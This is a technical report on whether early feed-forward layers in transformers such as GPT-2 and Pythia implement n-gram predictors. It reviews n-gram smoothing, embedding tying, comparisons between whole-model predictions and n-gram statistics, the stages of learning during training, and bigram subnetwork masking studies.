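# Do early transformer MLP layers implement n-gram predictors?

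## N-gram models, early feed-forward layers and what "implementing" means

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The oldest practical way to get these probabilities is by counting, as n-gram models do. An n-gram model finds every place in a training corpus where the text's last n−1 tokens occur in the same order, and predicts each possible next token in proportion to how often it followed them. According to *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij et al., 2024), n-gram models were dominant for nearly three decades, until neural language models overtook them.

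Most neural language models today are transformers, which pass text through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Since the current token alone already narrows down the next one, we should expect a trained network to contain some trace of n-gram counts, even though nobody writes them in. It is harder to say where that trace is and how exact it is. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that the parameters behind predictions from the current token were concentrated in the first block's feed-forward layer, so that layer is the obvious place to look. To ask whether it implements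 an n-gram model, we first need to settle what an n-gram model computes and what the layer receives.

### Counting and smoothing

Let h stand for the history, meaning the last n−1 tokens, and x for a candidate next token. The raw estimate divides one count by another:

P(x | h) = count(h followed by x) / count(h)

With n = 1 there is no history, and the estimate is the overall frequency of x in the corpus (a unigram model). With n = 2 the history is the current token (a bigram model), and with n = 3 it is the current token and the one before it (a trigram model). The formula assumes that earlier tokens make no difference, which is false of every human language but keeps the table manageable for small n. A vocabulary of V tokens has V² possible pairs and V³ possible triples. A common vocabulary size of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, and no corpus contains more than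 a small fraction of the triples. The raw estimate gives probability zero to every continuation missing from the corpus, so, as Malagutti and colleagues point out, any text that contains a single unseen n-gram also has probability zero.

Smoothing methods are fixed rules that move some probability from seen continuations to unseen ones. To see how they differ, suppose that only four continuations are possible, a, b, c and d, and that the history h occurred ten times in the corpus, followed six times by a, three times by b, once by c and never by d.

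| Continuation | Count after h | Raw estimate | Add-one | Unigram frequency | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| b | 3 | 0.30 | 0.286 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| c | 1 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Add-λ smoothing adds λ to the count of every possible continuation. With λ = 1 the counts become 7, 4, 2 and 1, so d receives 1/14, or about 0.07. (The general formula in Malagutti and colleagues also reserves a share for an end-of-text symbol, which the example leaves out.) Interpolation, which goes back to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980, mixes the estimate from the longer history with one from a shorter history. The last column gives the bigram estimate a weight of 0.8 and the unigram frequency a weight of 0.2, so a gets 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. The unseen d gets 0.08, more than with add-one smoothing, because d is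 a common token overall. For longer histories the rule is applied recursively, so the trigram estimate is mixed with the already smoothed bigram estimate.

Backoff uses a shorter history only when the corpus doesn't contain h followed by x. The model then drops the oldest token of h and uses the counts for the remaining history. When the corpus does contain h followed by x, the model uses that count, perhaps after reducing it slightly. These reductions leave some probability for the unseen continuations, since the total must still be one. Katz's 1987 version leaves large counts unchanged, reduces counts up to a small threshold by a fraction that depends on their size, and divides the freed probability among the unseen continuations in proportion to their probability under the shorter history. In the example, d would receive all of it because it is the only unseen continuation.

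These rules would require a network to store different information. Suppose that h had occurred a thousand times, with counts of 600, 300, 100 and 0. The raw estimates would be the same as before. Add-one smoothing would now give 0.599, 0.300, 0.101 and 0.001, because adding one to each count makes little difference when the total is a thousand. Interpolation with a fixed weight would still give 0.56, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.08. A network that carries out add-one smoothing therefore needs some record of how often each history occurred, whereas fixed-weight interpolation needs only the proportions and the unigram frequencies.

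The smoothing rules are also hard to tell apart from their outputs. All the smoothed columns rank the four continuations in the same order, so separating them takes a finer measure than comparing top predictions. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. If a came next, the surprisal is 0.69 under add-one smoothing and 0.58 under interpolation, using natural logarithms. Variational distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and is 0.069 between these two columns. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the difference in log-probability, weighted by the first distribution. It is about 0.013 from the add-one column to the interpolated column, but infinite from the add-one column to the raw column, because the raw estimate gives zero probability to a continuation that add-one smoothing allows.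 Smoothing rules differ mostly on rare and unseen continuations, which get little weight in an average over ordinary text.

Malagutti and colleagues prove that, for n-gram models, add-λ smoothing is equivalent to label smoothing, a common training penalty that pulls a neural network's predicted probabilities towards the uniform distribution. They also turn other smoothing rules into penalties of this kind. One can therefore use such penalties to push a network towards smoothed counts. If a transformer is trained on plain text without one, any smoothing it shows must come from its architecture, its limited capacity or the course of its training.

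### The parts of a transformer

Two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, appear often in this report. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of research models of the same name, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their training data is public and each model has 154 saved checkpoints, so anyone can trace what a given layer learned and when.

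Both work in the same broad way, which Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes for GPT-2. An embedding table holds one vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. The vector for the current token starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position of the text. Each attention and feed-forward layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all of them, which gives the predicted probabilities. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size.

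The feed-forward layer itself is short to write down:

FF(x) = W_out · g(W_in · x)

Here g is a simple non-linear function that nearly shuts off negative inputs and lets positive ones through, and the formula omits bias terms. In the smallest GPT-2, the matrix W_in maps the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 intermediate values, the neurons, and W_out maps them back to 768. Each neuron has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all neurons. Such a layer could serve as a lookup table in which a neuron responds to a token, or a group of tokens, and adds a vector that raises the logits of whatever tends to follow. With 3,072 neurons for some 50,000 tokens, the layer has too few neurons to give each token its own, and how much of an n-gram table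 it can hold is a separate question.

Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities. To reproduce the add-one column of the example, the logits for a, b, c and d would have to be the logarithms of 7, 4, 2 and 1, which are 1.95, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, up to a constant added to all four. To reproduce the raw column, the logit for d would have to be minus infinity, which is impossible with finite weights. Every transformer therefore smooths to some degree, but it may not follow any of the smoothing rules that statisticians devised.

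### What the first feed-forward layer receives

The first feed-forward layer receives different input in the two families. In GPT-2, the residual stream begins as the sum of a token vector and a vector for the token's absolute position in the text, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) explains. The first block's attention layer adds its output to this sum before the feed-forward layer receives it, so the feed-forward layer's input combines the current token, its position, and whatever attention retrieved from earlier tokens.

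This last ingredient can matter a great deal, because if some part of the attention layer picks out the preceding token, the feed-forward layer has both tokens in its input and could in principle compute a trigram prediction. Attention can even contribute such statistics without a feed-forward layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers as a bigram model combined with "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely". This description is approximate, because the attention weights at a position add up to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others, and the effect of A depends on what else is in the text. The claim that GPT-2's first feed-forward layer computes bigrams needs a check on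 how much the other ingredients change that layer's output.

Pythia's design settles much of this in advance. Biderman and colleagues run attention and feed-forward in parallel, a choice that they made for training efficiency: both layers of a block read the same residual stream, and the block adds both results afterwards. They also use rotary position embeddings. As Nanda explains, this method adds nothing to the residual stream and acts only inside attention, on the comparison between two positions. Leaving the normalisation aside, the first block looks like this in the two families, with x standing for the vector that enters it:

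GPT-2: y = x + Attn(x), then output = y + FF(y), where x = token vector + position vector

Pythia: output = x + Attn(x) + FF(x), where x = token vector

The first feed-forward layer of a Pythia model therefore receives only the current token. Running the layer once on each token in the vocabulary and recording the output vectors would fully describe what it does on any text. It cannot compute a trigram prediction or count anything within the current input. Any function of two tokens requires attention, so the earliest feed-forward layer in Pythia that could hold trigrams is the one in the second block.

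However, a layer that the architecture restricts to the current token need not be a bigram predictor. It might add information about spelling, grammatical category or meaning that only later layers turn into predictions.

### A transformer with no layers

Bigram prediction does not require a feed-forward layer. Elhage and colleagues begin their analysis with a "zero-layer" transformer, which looks up the embedding of the current token and passes it directly to the unembedding. The whole model is the product W_U W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This product is a table that gives, for each pair of tokens, the logit of the second token given the first. Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best match how often each token follows each other token, in which case the product approximates the logarithm of the bigram probabilities.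 Elhage and colleagues note the parallel to early word embeddings, which Levy and Goldberg interpreted in 2014 as a compressed table of log-likelihoods.

The match is approximate, partly because the table is compressed. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but in the smallest GPT-2 it is the product of two matrices with a shared dimension of 768. Its rank is therefore at most 768, which means every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 patterns. Such a product can capture broad regularities (an article tends to precede a noun or an adjective) and some strong individual pairs, but it cannot represent an arbitrary table.

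The same product occurs in every larger transformer. The residual stream is a sum, so the current token's embedding reaches the unembedding along with everything the layers add. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only affect bigram statistics. They do not expect it to equal the bigram table in a full model, because other parts of the network predict some of the same continuations. The direct path often handles the specific pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as their example of "Obama" following "Barack".

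### Tied and untied embeddings

Many models use one matrix for both jobs, so W_U is the transpose of W_E. GPT-2 has such tied embeddings. Tying saves memory, especially in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two matrices make up 73.4 per cent of all parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which keeps them separate.

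Tying the embedding and unembedding weights limits bigram prediction, because the logit of token j after token i becomes the inner product of their two embedding vectors, which is the same in either order. Bigram frequencies depend on order. Nanda gives the example of " The", which often follows a full stop, although a full stop hardly ever follows " The".

Over a long text, the symmetry makes a tied model with no layers generate each pair of tokens about as often as its reverse. Let s(i, j) be the inner product of the vectors for tokens i and j. The softmax divides each row by its total, Z(i), so the probability of j after i is exp s(i, j) / Z(i). These conditional probabilities need not be symmetric, because the totals differ between rows. But when the model generates a very long text, each token from the one before, token i appears with a frequency proportional to Z(i). The pair "i j"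 therefore appears with a frequency proportional to Z(i) × exp s(i, j) / Z(i), which equals exp s(i, j), and the pair "j i" has the same frequency. A model that generates "Barack Obama" a thousand times would also have to generate "Obama Barack" about a thousand times. The normalisation step before the unembedding loosens this constraint somewhat, because it rescales each row by its own factor, but the underlying similarities stay symmetric.

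A second consequence is repetition. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which tends to exceed its product with any other vector. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a detailed study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, notes that the direct path in a tied model therefore predicts the current token again. Aryaman Arora reported in a comment on the Alignment Forum that this is almost exactly what happens with GPT-2's embedding matrix when a token skips all the layers. The repetition is not mathematically necessary, though. When he tried the same thing with GPT-Neo, a different family, the prediction was always the token with the longest vector, because all of GPT-Neo's vectors share a large constant component. But in GPT-2 something has to undo the repetition and supply the missing direction from "Barack" to "Obama", and the first feed-forward layer is the earliest layer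 with a non-linear function that could do this token by token.

Other evidence from GPT-2 agrees with this without proving it. *Copy Suppression* describes an experiment that subtracts the original token embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first feed-forward layer adds its output. On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents, the model's average surprisal went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the rest of the network hardly needs the original embedding after the first block. The study therefore treats the output of the first feed-forward layer, computed with attention switched off, as the token's "effective embedding", which replaces the tied vector with one that is more useful to later layers. The experiment does not show whether the layer supplies a better vector for identifying the current token or a set of bigram logits.

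Certain attention heads near the end of GPT-2, like the first feed-forward layer, might correct the repetition that tied embeddings cause. These heads lower the probability of tokens already in the text, and *Copy Suppression* considers the idea that they formed during training to cancel that repetition. However, such heads also appear in models with untied embeddings, which is evidence against this idea.

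Lopardo and colleagues measured how far tied vectors are from what early layers could use by comparing a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After the best linear mapping between the matrices, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied run's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. They then trained a linear translation from each layer to the model's final predictions and measured the remaining KL divergence. At the input, before any information from other tokens has arrived, it was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying may not account for the whole gap. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the early layers of tied models contribute less effectively. Another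 possible reading is that those layers have more divergence to remove.

The argument for a correction is no longer convincing when the embeddings are untied. The two matrices can differ, so their product can be as asymmetric as the bigram table requires, within the limit on its rank. The built-in repetition also disappears. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that the input and output vectors of the same token are largely orthogonal in several untied models, so their inner product is near zero. Bertolotti and Cazzola, in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect the two to differ. They find that input embeddings tend to group words with similar meanings, while output embeddings tend to group words that appear in similar contexts.

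In Pythia, the first feed-forward layer adds no new power to predict bigrams along the direct path. Suppose the layer adds the vector f(t) whenever the current token is t. If we delete the layer and add f(t) to row t of the embedding table instead, the sum in the residual stream after the first block stays the same, except for any change in the output of the first block's attention layer, which now reads the altered row. The feed-forward layer does let the model give the first attention layer a different vector from the one it gives everything after it. Training could store bigram statistics in the table, in the layer, or partly in each, and we can only find out which by measuring. Chang and Bergen found their bigram parameters in the first feed-forward layer of both Pythia and GPT-2, which suggests that tying is not the whole explanation. However, they left the embedding tables out of their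 search, so their result does not measure how much bigram information the tables hold.

### Three standards of evidence

Someone who claims that an early feed-forward layer implements an n-gram model may mean that the layer's outputs match those of an n-gram model, that the n-gram function can be isolated in the layer, or that the full model relies on the layer for that function. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

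Matching outputs are the easiest to test, by comparing the model's predictions on many texts with a table of counts. A close match shows that the model behaves like an n-gram model on those texts, but not which layer is responsible. The choice of measure also matters. Squaring the add-one probabilities from the example and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.70, 0.23, 0.06 and 0.01. Within this history, the surprisals of the two distributions correlate perfectly, although the first continuation has a probability of 0.50 in one and 0.70 in the other. A high correlation between surprisals is therefore good evidence that a model has learned which continuations are likelier than others, but weak evidence that it follows a particular smoothing rule.

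One way to isolate the layer's function is to run the layer on every token, multiply the result by the unembedding, and compare each row with the logarithms of the counts. The direct path complicates this comparison because it also contributes to the logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current token is d and that a tied embedding gives the four continuations, with d last, logits of 0, 0, 0 and 3. To produce the add-one probabilities, the layer must add 1.95, 1.39, 0.69 and −3. Taken alone, these logits give d a probability of 0.004, and the right value of 0.071 appears only when the direct path's logits are included. A layer can therefore contribute exactly what bigram prediction requires and still look wrong in isolation. The alternative is to run part of the network with all other parameters set to zero, as Chang and Bergen do to test whether a set of parameters is sufficient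 for bigram predictions. This method risks the opposite error, because a flexible enough search may assemble a function that the network never used as a unit.

Researchers usually test whether the layer is necessary to the full model by ablation, which means removing the component and measuring what the model loses. Chang and Bergen explain why this test and a test of sufficiency can't replace each other. A component that performs one indispensable step of a computation is necessary but not sufficient, while one that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary. Ablation can also understate what a component does. *Copy Suppression* documents self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where later attention heads change their behaviour and partly compensate when researchers disable earlier ones.

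For the first feed-forward layer, the opposite error is the bigger worry. If later layers identify the current token from this layer's output, as the effective-embedding experiment suggests for GPT-2, removing the layer will ruin the model's predictions whether or not it stores bigram statistics. A more informative experiment would replace the layer's output with one computed from an explicit table of counts and check whether the rest of the network behaves as before.

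## Whole-model predictions compared with n-gram counts

The simplest way to look for n-grams in a trained transformer is to compare the whole model's predictions with n-gram counts from its training corpus. Nguyen (2024) did this in unusual detail in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. His main model had 160 million parameters and twelve blocks. He trained it for four passes over TinyStories, 480 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and counted the n-grams in the same corpus. To check that the results didn't depend on such simple text, he also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

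### Rules that keep, drop or marginalise tokens

Unlike ordinary n-gram models, Nguyen's rules can skip tokens, which loosely imitates attention. A rule covers at most the last seven tokens, and keeps, drops or marginalises each one. Marginalising a token means accepting any token in its place. The rule's probabilities come from how often each token followed the resulting pattern in the corpus.

One of his examples comes from a story about a rhinoceros named Roxy. After "Roxy loved to", the model's top prediction was "play", and so was that of the rule closest to the model's whole distribution. (The story continued with "climb".) The tokeniser splits the name into "R" and "oxy". The rule kept "loved", "to" and the full stop before the name, dropped one half of the name and marginalised the other. With a question mark for any single token, the rule is:

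P(x) = count(. ? loved to x) / count(. ? loved to)

This pools all sentences that begin with a one-token subject followed by "loved to", such as "She loved to". A dropped token leaves no gap in the pattern, so dropping both halves of the name would have required a full stop directly before "loved".

Nguyen ran the model on 100 unseen stories, about 22,000 tokens. At each position he measured the variational distance between the model's distribution and each rule's distribution, and called the closest rule optimal. The table shows how often the optimal rule and the model had the same top token, depending on how many tokens of context the rules could use.

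| Rules allowed | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Average distance, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff (a single rule) | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 0.466 |
| Unbroken histories of any length | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| Keep or drop | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% | 0.335 |
| Keep, drop or marginalise | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% | 0.274 |

The backoff rule in the first row uses the longest recent history that occurs in the corpus, with undiscounted counts. When Nguyen selected rules by the largest difference on any single token instead of by variational distance, the best figure rose slightly, to 79 per cent. On Wikipedia, the single-token measure gave 68 per cent and variational distance gave 65 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for backoff.

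### Choosing the rule afterwards

These figures depend on which rule Nguyen chooses after seeing the model's prediction. He gives the number of distinct rules for seven tokens as 378. That is probably a slip, since his figures for one to six tokens are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233, and counting the same way for seven gives 610. With hundreds of candidates, one may come close to the model's prediction by luck.

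Nguyen considers an extreme version of this worry, in which the set contains one rule for each token in the vocabulary, giving that token all the probability. Some rule would then always match the model's top token. He replies that these rules would be far from the model's predictions whenever the model spread its probability over several tokens (a distance of at least 0.5 for an even split between two), whereas the average distance of his own optimal rules falls from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. This answers the extreme case, but the distance could not have risen with more context, because each larger set of rules contains the smaller ones. Only the size of the fall is informative, and Nguyen doesn't report how far the distance would fall if he added the same number of irrelevant rules.

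Comparing the first two rows of the table shows part of the effect of hindsight. Both use the same counts for unbroken histories of up to seven tokens, but the first always uses the longest history available, while the second uses whichever fits the model's prediction best. This choice alone adds 8.9 percentage points. In the story about Roxy, the best unbroken history after ", and hills. One day" was all six tokens, a sequence that occurs once in the corpus. The much shorter sequence ". One day," occurs more than 700,000 times, so a comma was the obvious prediction anyway. The six-token history probably fit best because a history that occurs once gives its continuation a probability of exactly one, which was slightly closer to the model's near-certain prediction. The match therefore doesn't show that the model looked up the longer sequence.

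However, some of those 8.9 points may reflect real structure. The longest available history often has very few occurrences, and a good smoothing method would give it less weight. Nguyen left such methods out of his rules for simplicity. A single smoothed n-gram model, with no choice of rule, might agree with the transformer more often than his backoff rule does. I would treat 56.7 per cent as a low baseline and 78.0 per cent as a generous upper figure.

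The model's top prediction was the actual next token 69.6 per cent of the time, so always naming the next token in the story would have matched the model almost as often as the optimal rule did. The average distance of 0.274 is also large compared with the gap between smoothing methods in the previous section's four-token example, where add-one smoothing and interpolation were only 0.069 apart.

Nguyen also trained models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters for one pass over each corpus. On TinyStories, accuracy rose with model size from 63.2 to 66.9 per cent, but agreement with the optimal rule hardly changed (77.9 per cent for the smallest model and 78.2 for the largest). The larger models may be better at selecting among the same statistics, or the set of rules may be flexible enough to follow any competent model. Separating these possibilities would require fixing the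 method of choosing a rule in advance and testing it on new text. Nguyen says his rules describe the predictions but do not explain them, because an explanation would have to predict which rule applies and why.

### Contexts on which separately trained models agree

The rules match the model's predictions much better in some contexts than in others. Nguyen trained five copies of the 160-million-parameter model on the same stories in different orders, and sampled about 6,000 seven-token contexts, from very rare to very common. For each context, he measured the average distance between the five models' predictions, and the average distance from those predictions to that of the best single rule, allowing only rules that use unbroken histories.

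For the most common contexts, the models' predictions were close to the raw counts for the full seven tokens, as one would expect from the training objective. For rarer contexts, the match varied widely. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions nearly matched the count and others had almost no overlap with it. Agreement between the five models was a better guide than frequency to whether a rule would fit their predictions. Where the models agreed, some rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare and the rule had to use a shorter history. Nguyen interprets this as backoff, and he found nearly the same pattern for six-token contexts in Wikipedia.

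Disagreement between the models goes with a poor fit as a matter of arithmetic, since five predictions that are far apart can't all be close to one rule. That the fit is good when the models agree is a real finding, but it may have a simple explanation. Separately trained models agree most easily when the next token is nearly certain, for example in the middle of a name, and many n-gram rules will be right there too. Nguyen's plots relate the fit to agreement and to counts, so they do not rule this out.

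Agreement between models is not in itself evidence of n-gram prediction. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with the GPT-2 architecture and measured how strongly their surprisals correlated with one another over training. The correlation was highest when the models predicted roughly by token frequency and lowest as they approached 5-gram predictions. It then rose for the rest of training, after the models had passed their greatest similarity to each n-gram model.

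With one token of context, only the bigram rule is of interest, so no rule has to be chosen in hindsight. Nguyen gave the model each of the 22,800 distinct tokens in TinyStories on its own and compared its prediction with the bigram counts. He did the same with a second model, trained with attention restricted to the current token so that it could learn only bigrams. Both models' predictions were closer to the counts for frequent tokens than for rare ones, and the restricted model's were much closer overall. During training, the ordinary model almost never had to predict from a single token alone, so it was under little direct pressure to reproduce the bigram counts.

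Raw bigram counts would give the restricted model the lowest possible training loss, yet its predictions depart from them on rare tokens. Nguyen regards this as a failure of optimisation, but it could equally be called unintended smoothing. We cannot tell from average distances whether it resembles add-λ smoothing, interpolation or neither.

### The order of learning

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared the predictions of four networks with fixed unigram and bigram distributions at about 200 points during training. The networks were a GPT-2 model, BERT (a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides) and two LSTMs (recurrent networks without attention). In all four, the KL divergence from the unigram distribution fell and then rose. The divergence from the bigram distribution followed the same pattern but reached its lowest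 point later. The early drift towards unigram frequencies made predictions of some rare words worse than chance. For example, an LSTM's surprisal for "lollipop" at first increased because the word is rarer than the average vocabulary item.

The two stages overlap, because a bigram probability already contains the frequency of the next token. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) writes this as a sum:

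log P(x | w) = log P(x) + PMI(x; w)

The last term, pointwise mutual information, is positive when x is more likely after w than it is overall. A network that has learned only token frequencies will therefore also have moved closer to the bigram table. Chang and Bergen could separate this effect from bigram learning. During the unigram stage, the networks' divergence from the bigram distribution fell to roughly the divergence between the unigram and bigram distributions, which averaged 3.86 bits for the left-to-right models. It then kept falling while the networks moved away from the unigram distribution, and this second fall is the evidence that they learned bigrams.

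They add that transformers have no architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens, because they get information about position only from embeddings that start out random. This is convincing for BERT, which has to find the neighbours of a hidden word, but less so for GPT-2. GPT-2's residual stream starts with the current token, so bigrams are the only statistics relating the next token to earlier ones that the network can use before attention has learned anything.

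Later work extended the sequence to longer histories. Chang and colleagues' models most resembled a unigram model at around step 1,000 of a million, and then 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn. The text they generated changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of it was "the", commas and full stops, and after 1,000 steps most completions contained the phrase "of the first". Nguyen found the same order with his rules. The distance between the model's predictions and those of rules using up to four tokens of context eventually began to increase, while the distance for rules using six or seven tokens was still falling at the end of training.

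Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) report the broadest replication in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and two architectures that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. In every family, the correlation between the models' predictions and n-gram probabilities peaked in order of increasing n, up to five. Larger models later moved further away from the short n-grams than smaller ones did.

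Michaelov and colleagues fitted a single weighted sum at each checkpoint, whereas Nguyen chose a rule for each token. The sum predicted the log-probabilities of tens of thousands of words from each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding text. It explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance at the height of the unigram stage, and at least half at every later checkpoint. It did almost equally well on words left out of the fitting, so choosing the weights in hindsight is not a serious concern. Their target was easier than Nguyen's, though, because they predicted only the log-probability of the word that actually came next. And as with correlations between surprisals, the sum can explain much of the variance without matching the probabilities themselves.

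Frequency kept a positive weight in these sums even when the 5-gram probability was included, so the models favoured common words more than the 5-gram counts would justify. Interpolation with unigram frequencies has a similar effect, but it adds probabilities, whereas the fitted sum adds log-probabilities. The result therefore does not establish that the networks interpolate.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated text from n-gram models of Pythia's training corpus and measured how well Pythia predicted it at each checkpoint. A network that relies only on bigrams should do well on text that contains only bigram structure. The loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text did not rise, although the 3-gram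 loss levelled off at about the same time.

The second fall probably has a different cause. In the largest Pythia model, the loss on bigram text was about the same at every position early in training, but after step 8,000 it was lower at later positions. This suggests that the model had begun to infer the bigram table from the preceding text. A trained transformer can therefore predict bigram text well using in-context statistics, so good performance on such text late in training is weak evidence that the model has stored corpus counts. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) also finds a bigram stage before in-context learning emerges.

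Two studies follow the same progression in other ways. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses corpus counts to predict how strongly the smaller Pythia models favour the correct answer to a factual prompt. During training, the best-fitting weights shift from unigram counts to bigram and trigram counts. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that a single direction in a model's internal vectors encodes token frequencies. This direction appears within the first few thousand steps of Pythia's training and is still present in the released models, so the networks keep this information after their predictions stop relying mainly on token frequencies.

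Belrose and colleagues suggest a general reason for the order. They write a network's expected loss as a sum of terms that depend on statistics of the data, starting with averages and continuing with relationships between two, three or more variables. They argue heuristically that the simpler terms should dominate early in training. For text, they prove that these statistics are n-gram frequencies, counting combinations of tokens with gaps as well as adjacent tokens. In their experiments, image classifiers learned in a similar order, with averages and pairwise relationships between pixels coming before more complex patterns. The argument about training order concerns the data and the loss, and doesn't refer to any particular layer.

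### Similar predictions from different networks

All these comparisons examine only the model's predictions, not its internals. A model whose predictions have moved away from bigram counts may still contain the part that computed bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen found that bigram subnetworks persist long after the full model stops making bigram predictions.

A close match is equally weak evidence about where the computation happens. Michaelov and colleagues trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher across architectures. So networks with quite different components can make very similar predictions.

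## The parameters that produce bigram predictions in GPT-2 and Pythia

Chang and Bergen (NeurIPS 2025) searched trained models for a bigram subnetwork, a subset of the weights that predicts the next token as a bigram model would when all the other weights are set to zero. Their study is the most direct test of whether an early feed-forward layer makes such predictions. It covers four Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, and a GPT-2 Small that an earlier project had retrained, saving checkpoints during training.

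### Training a mask over frozen weights

The search leaves the model's weights as they are. It attaches an adjustable number to each weight, and a sigmoid function turns that number into a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight. A value of 1 keeps the weight and a value of 0 deletes it. All mask values start at 0.5. Chang and Bergen then run web text through the masked model and use gradient descent on the mask, not the weights, to reduce this loss:

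Loss(M, x) = CrossEntropy(P(x), MaskedModel_M(x)) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

x is a piece of text, M is the mask and P(x) is the bigram distribution at each position. The cross-entropy is lowest when the masked model's distribution equals the bigram distribution everywhere. In the penalty, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask values and |M| is their number, so the penalty equals λ times the share of weights that the mask keeps. The mask keeps a weight if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. With λ = 100 in Pythia 1B, keeping a million more weights raises the penalty by about 0.12, so they must lower the cross-entropy by more than that, measured in natural logarithms like the surprisals earlier in this report.

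The sigmoid gets steeper by a factor of 1.001 at each training step, which drives the mask values towards 0 or 1. Training stops when almost all the values are close to 0 or 1, usually after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Rounding them then gives a list of weights to keep. This method, continuous sparsification, comes from 2020 work on network pruning by Savarese and colleagues.

The mask doesn't cover the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix or the normalisation parameters. It also appears to exclude bias terms, because the reported number of maskable weights exactly equals the size of the attention and feed-forward matrices. In Pythia 1B, this excludes about 200 million of the 1.01 billion parameters, most of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Both matrices keep their trained values, and the search can only select among the weights that connect them.

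### Few weights are enough

For each model, the table shows how strongly the surprisals of the best subnetwork and of the full model correlate with those of the bigram distribution.

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 Small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.987 |
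| GPT-2 Medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

Small subnetworks can reach high correlations. Without a penalty (λ = 0), most masks keep about half of the weights, because nothing in the training removes weights that make no difference. Chang and Bergen found that the correlation levels off at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the full model. For detailed analysis, they chose the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of the one trained without a penalty. In Pythia 1B, this subnetwork has 1.38 million weights, or 0.17 per cent of the weights that could be masked, and a correlation of 0.959. In GPT-2 Large, it has about 730,000 weights and a correlation of 0.946. The subnetwork in Pythia 160M is much larger, with 7.2 million weights, or 8.5 per cent of those that could be masked.

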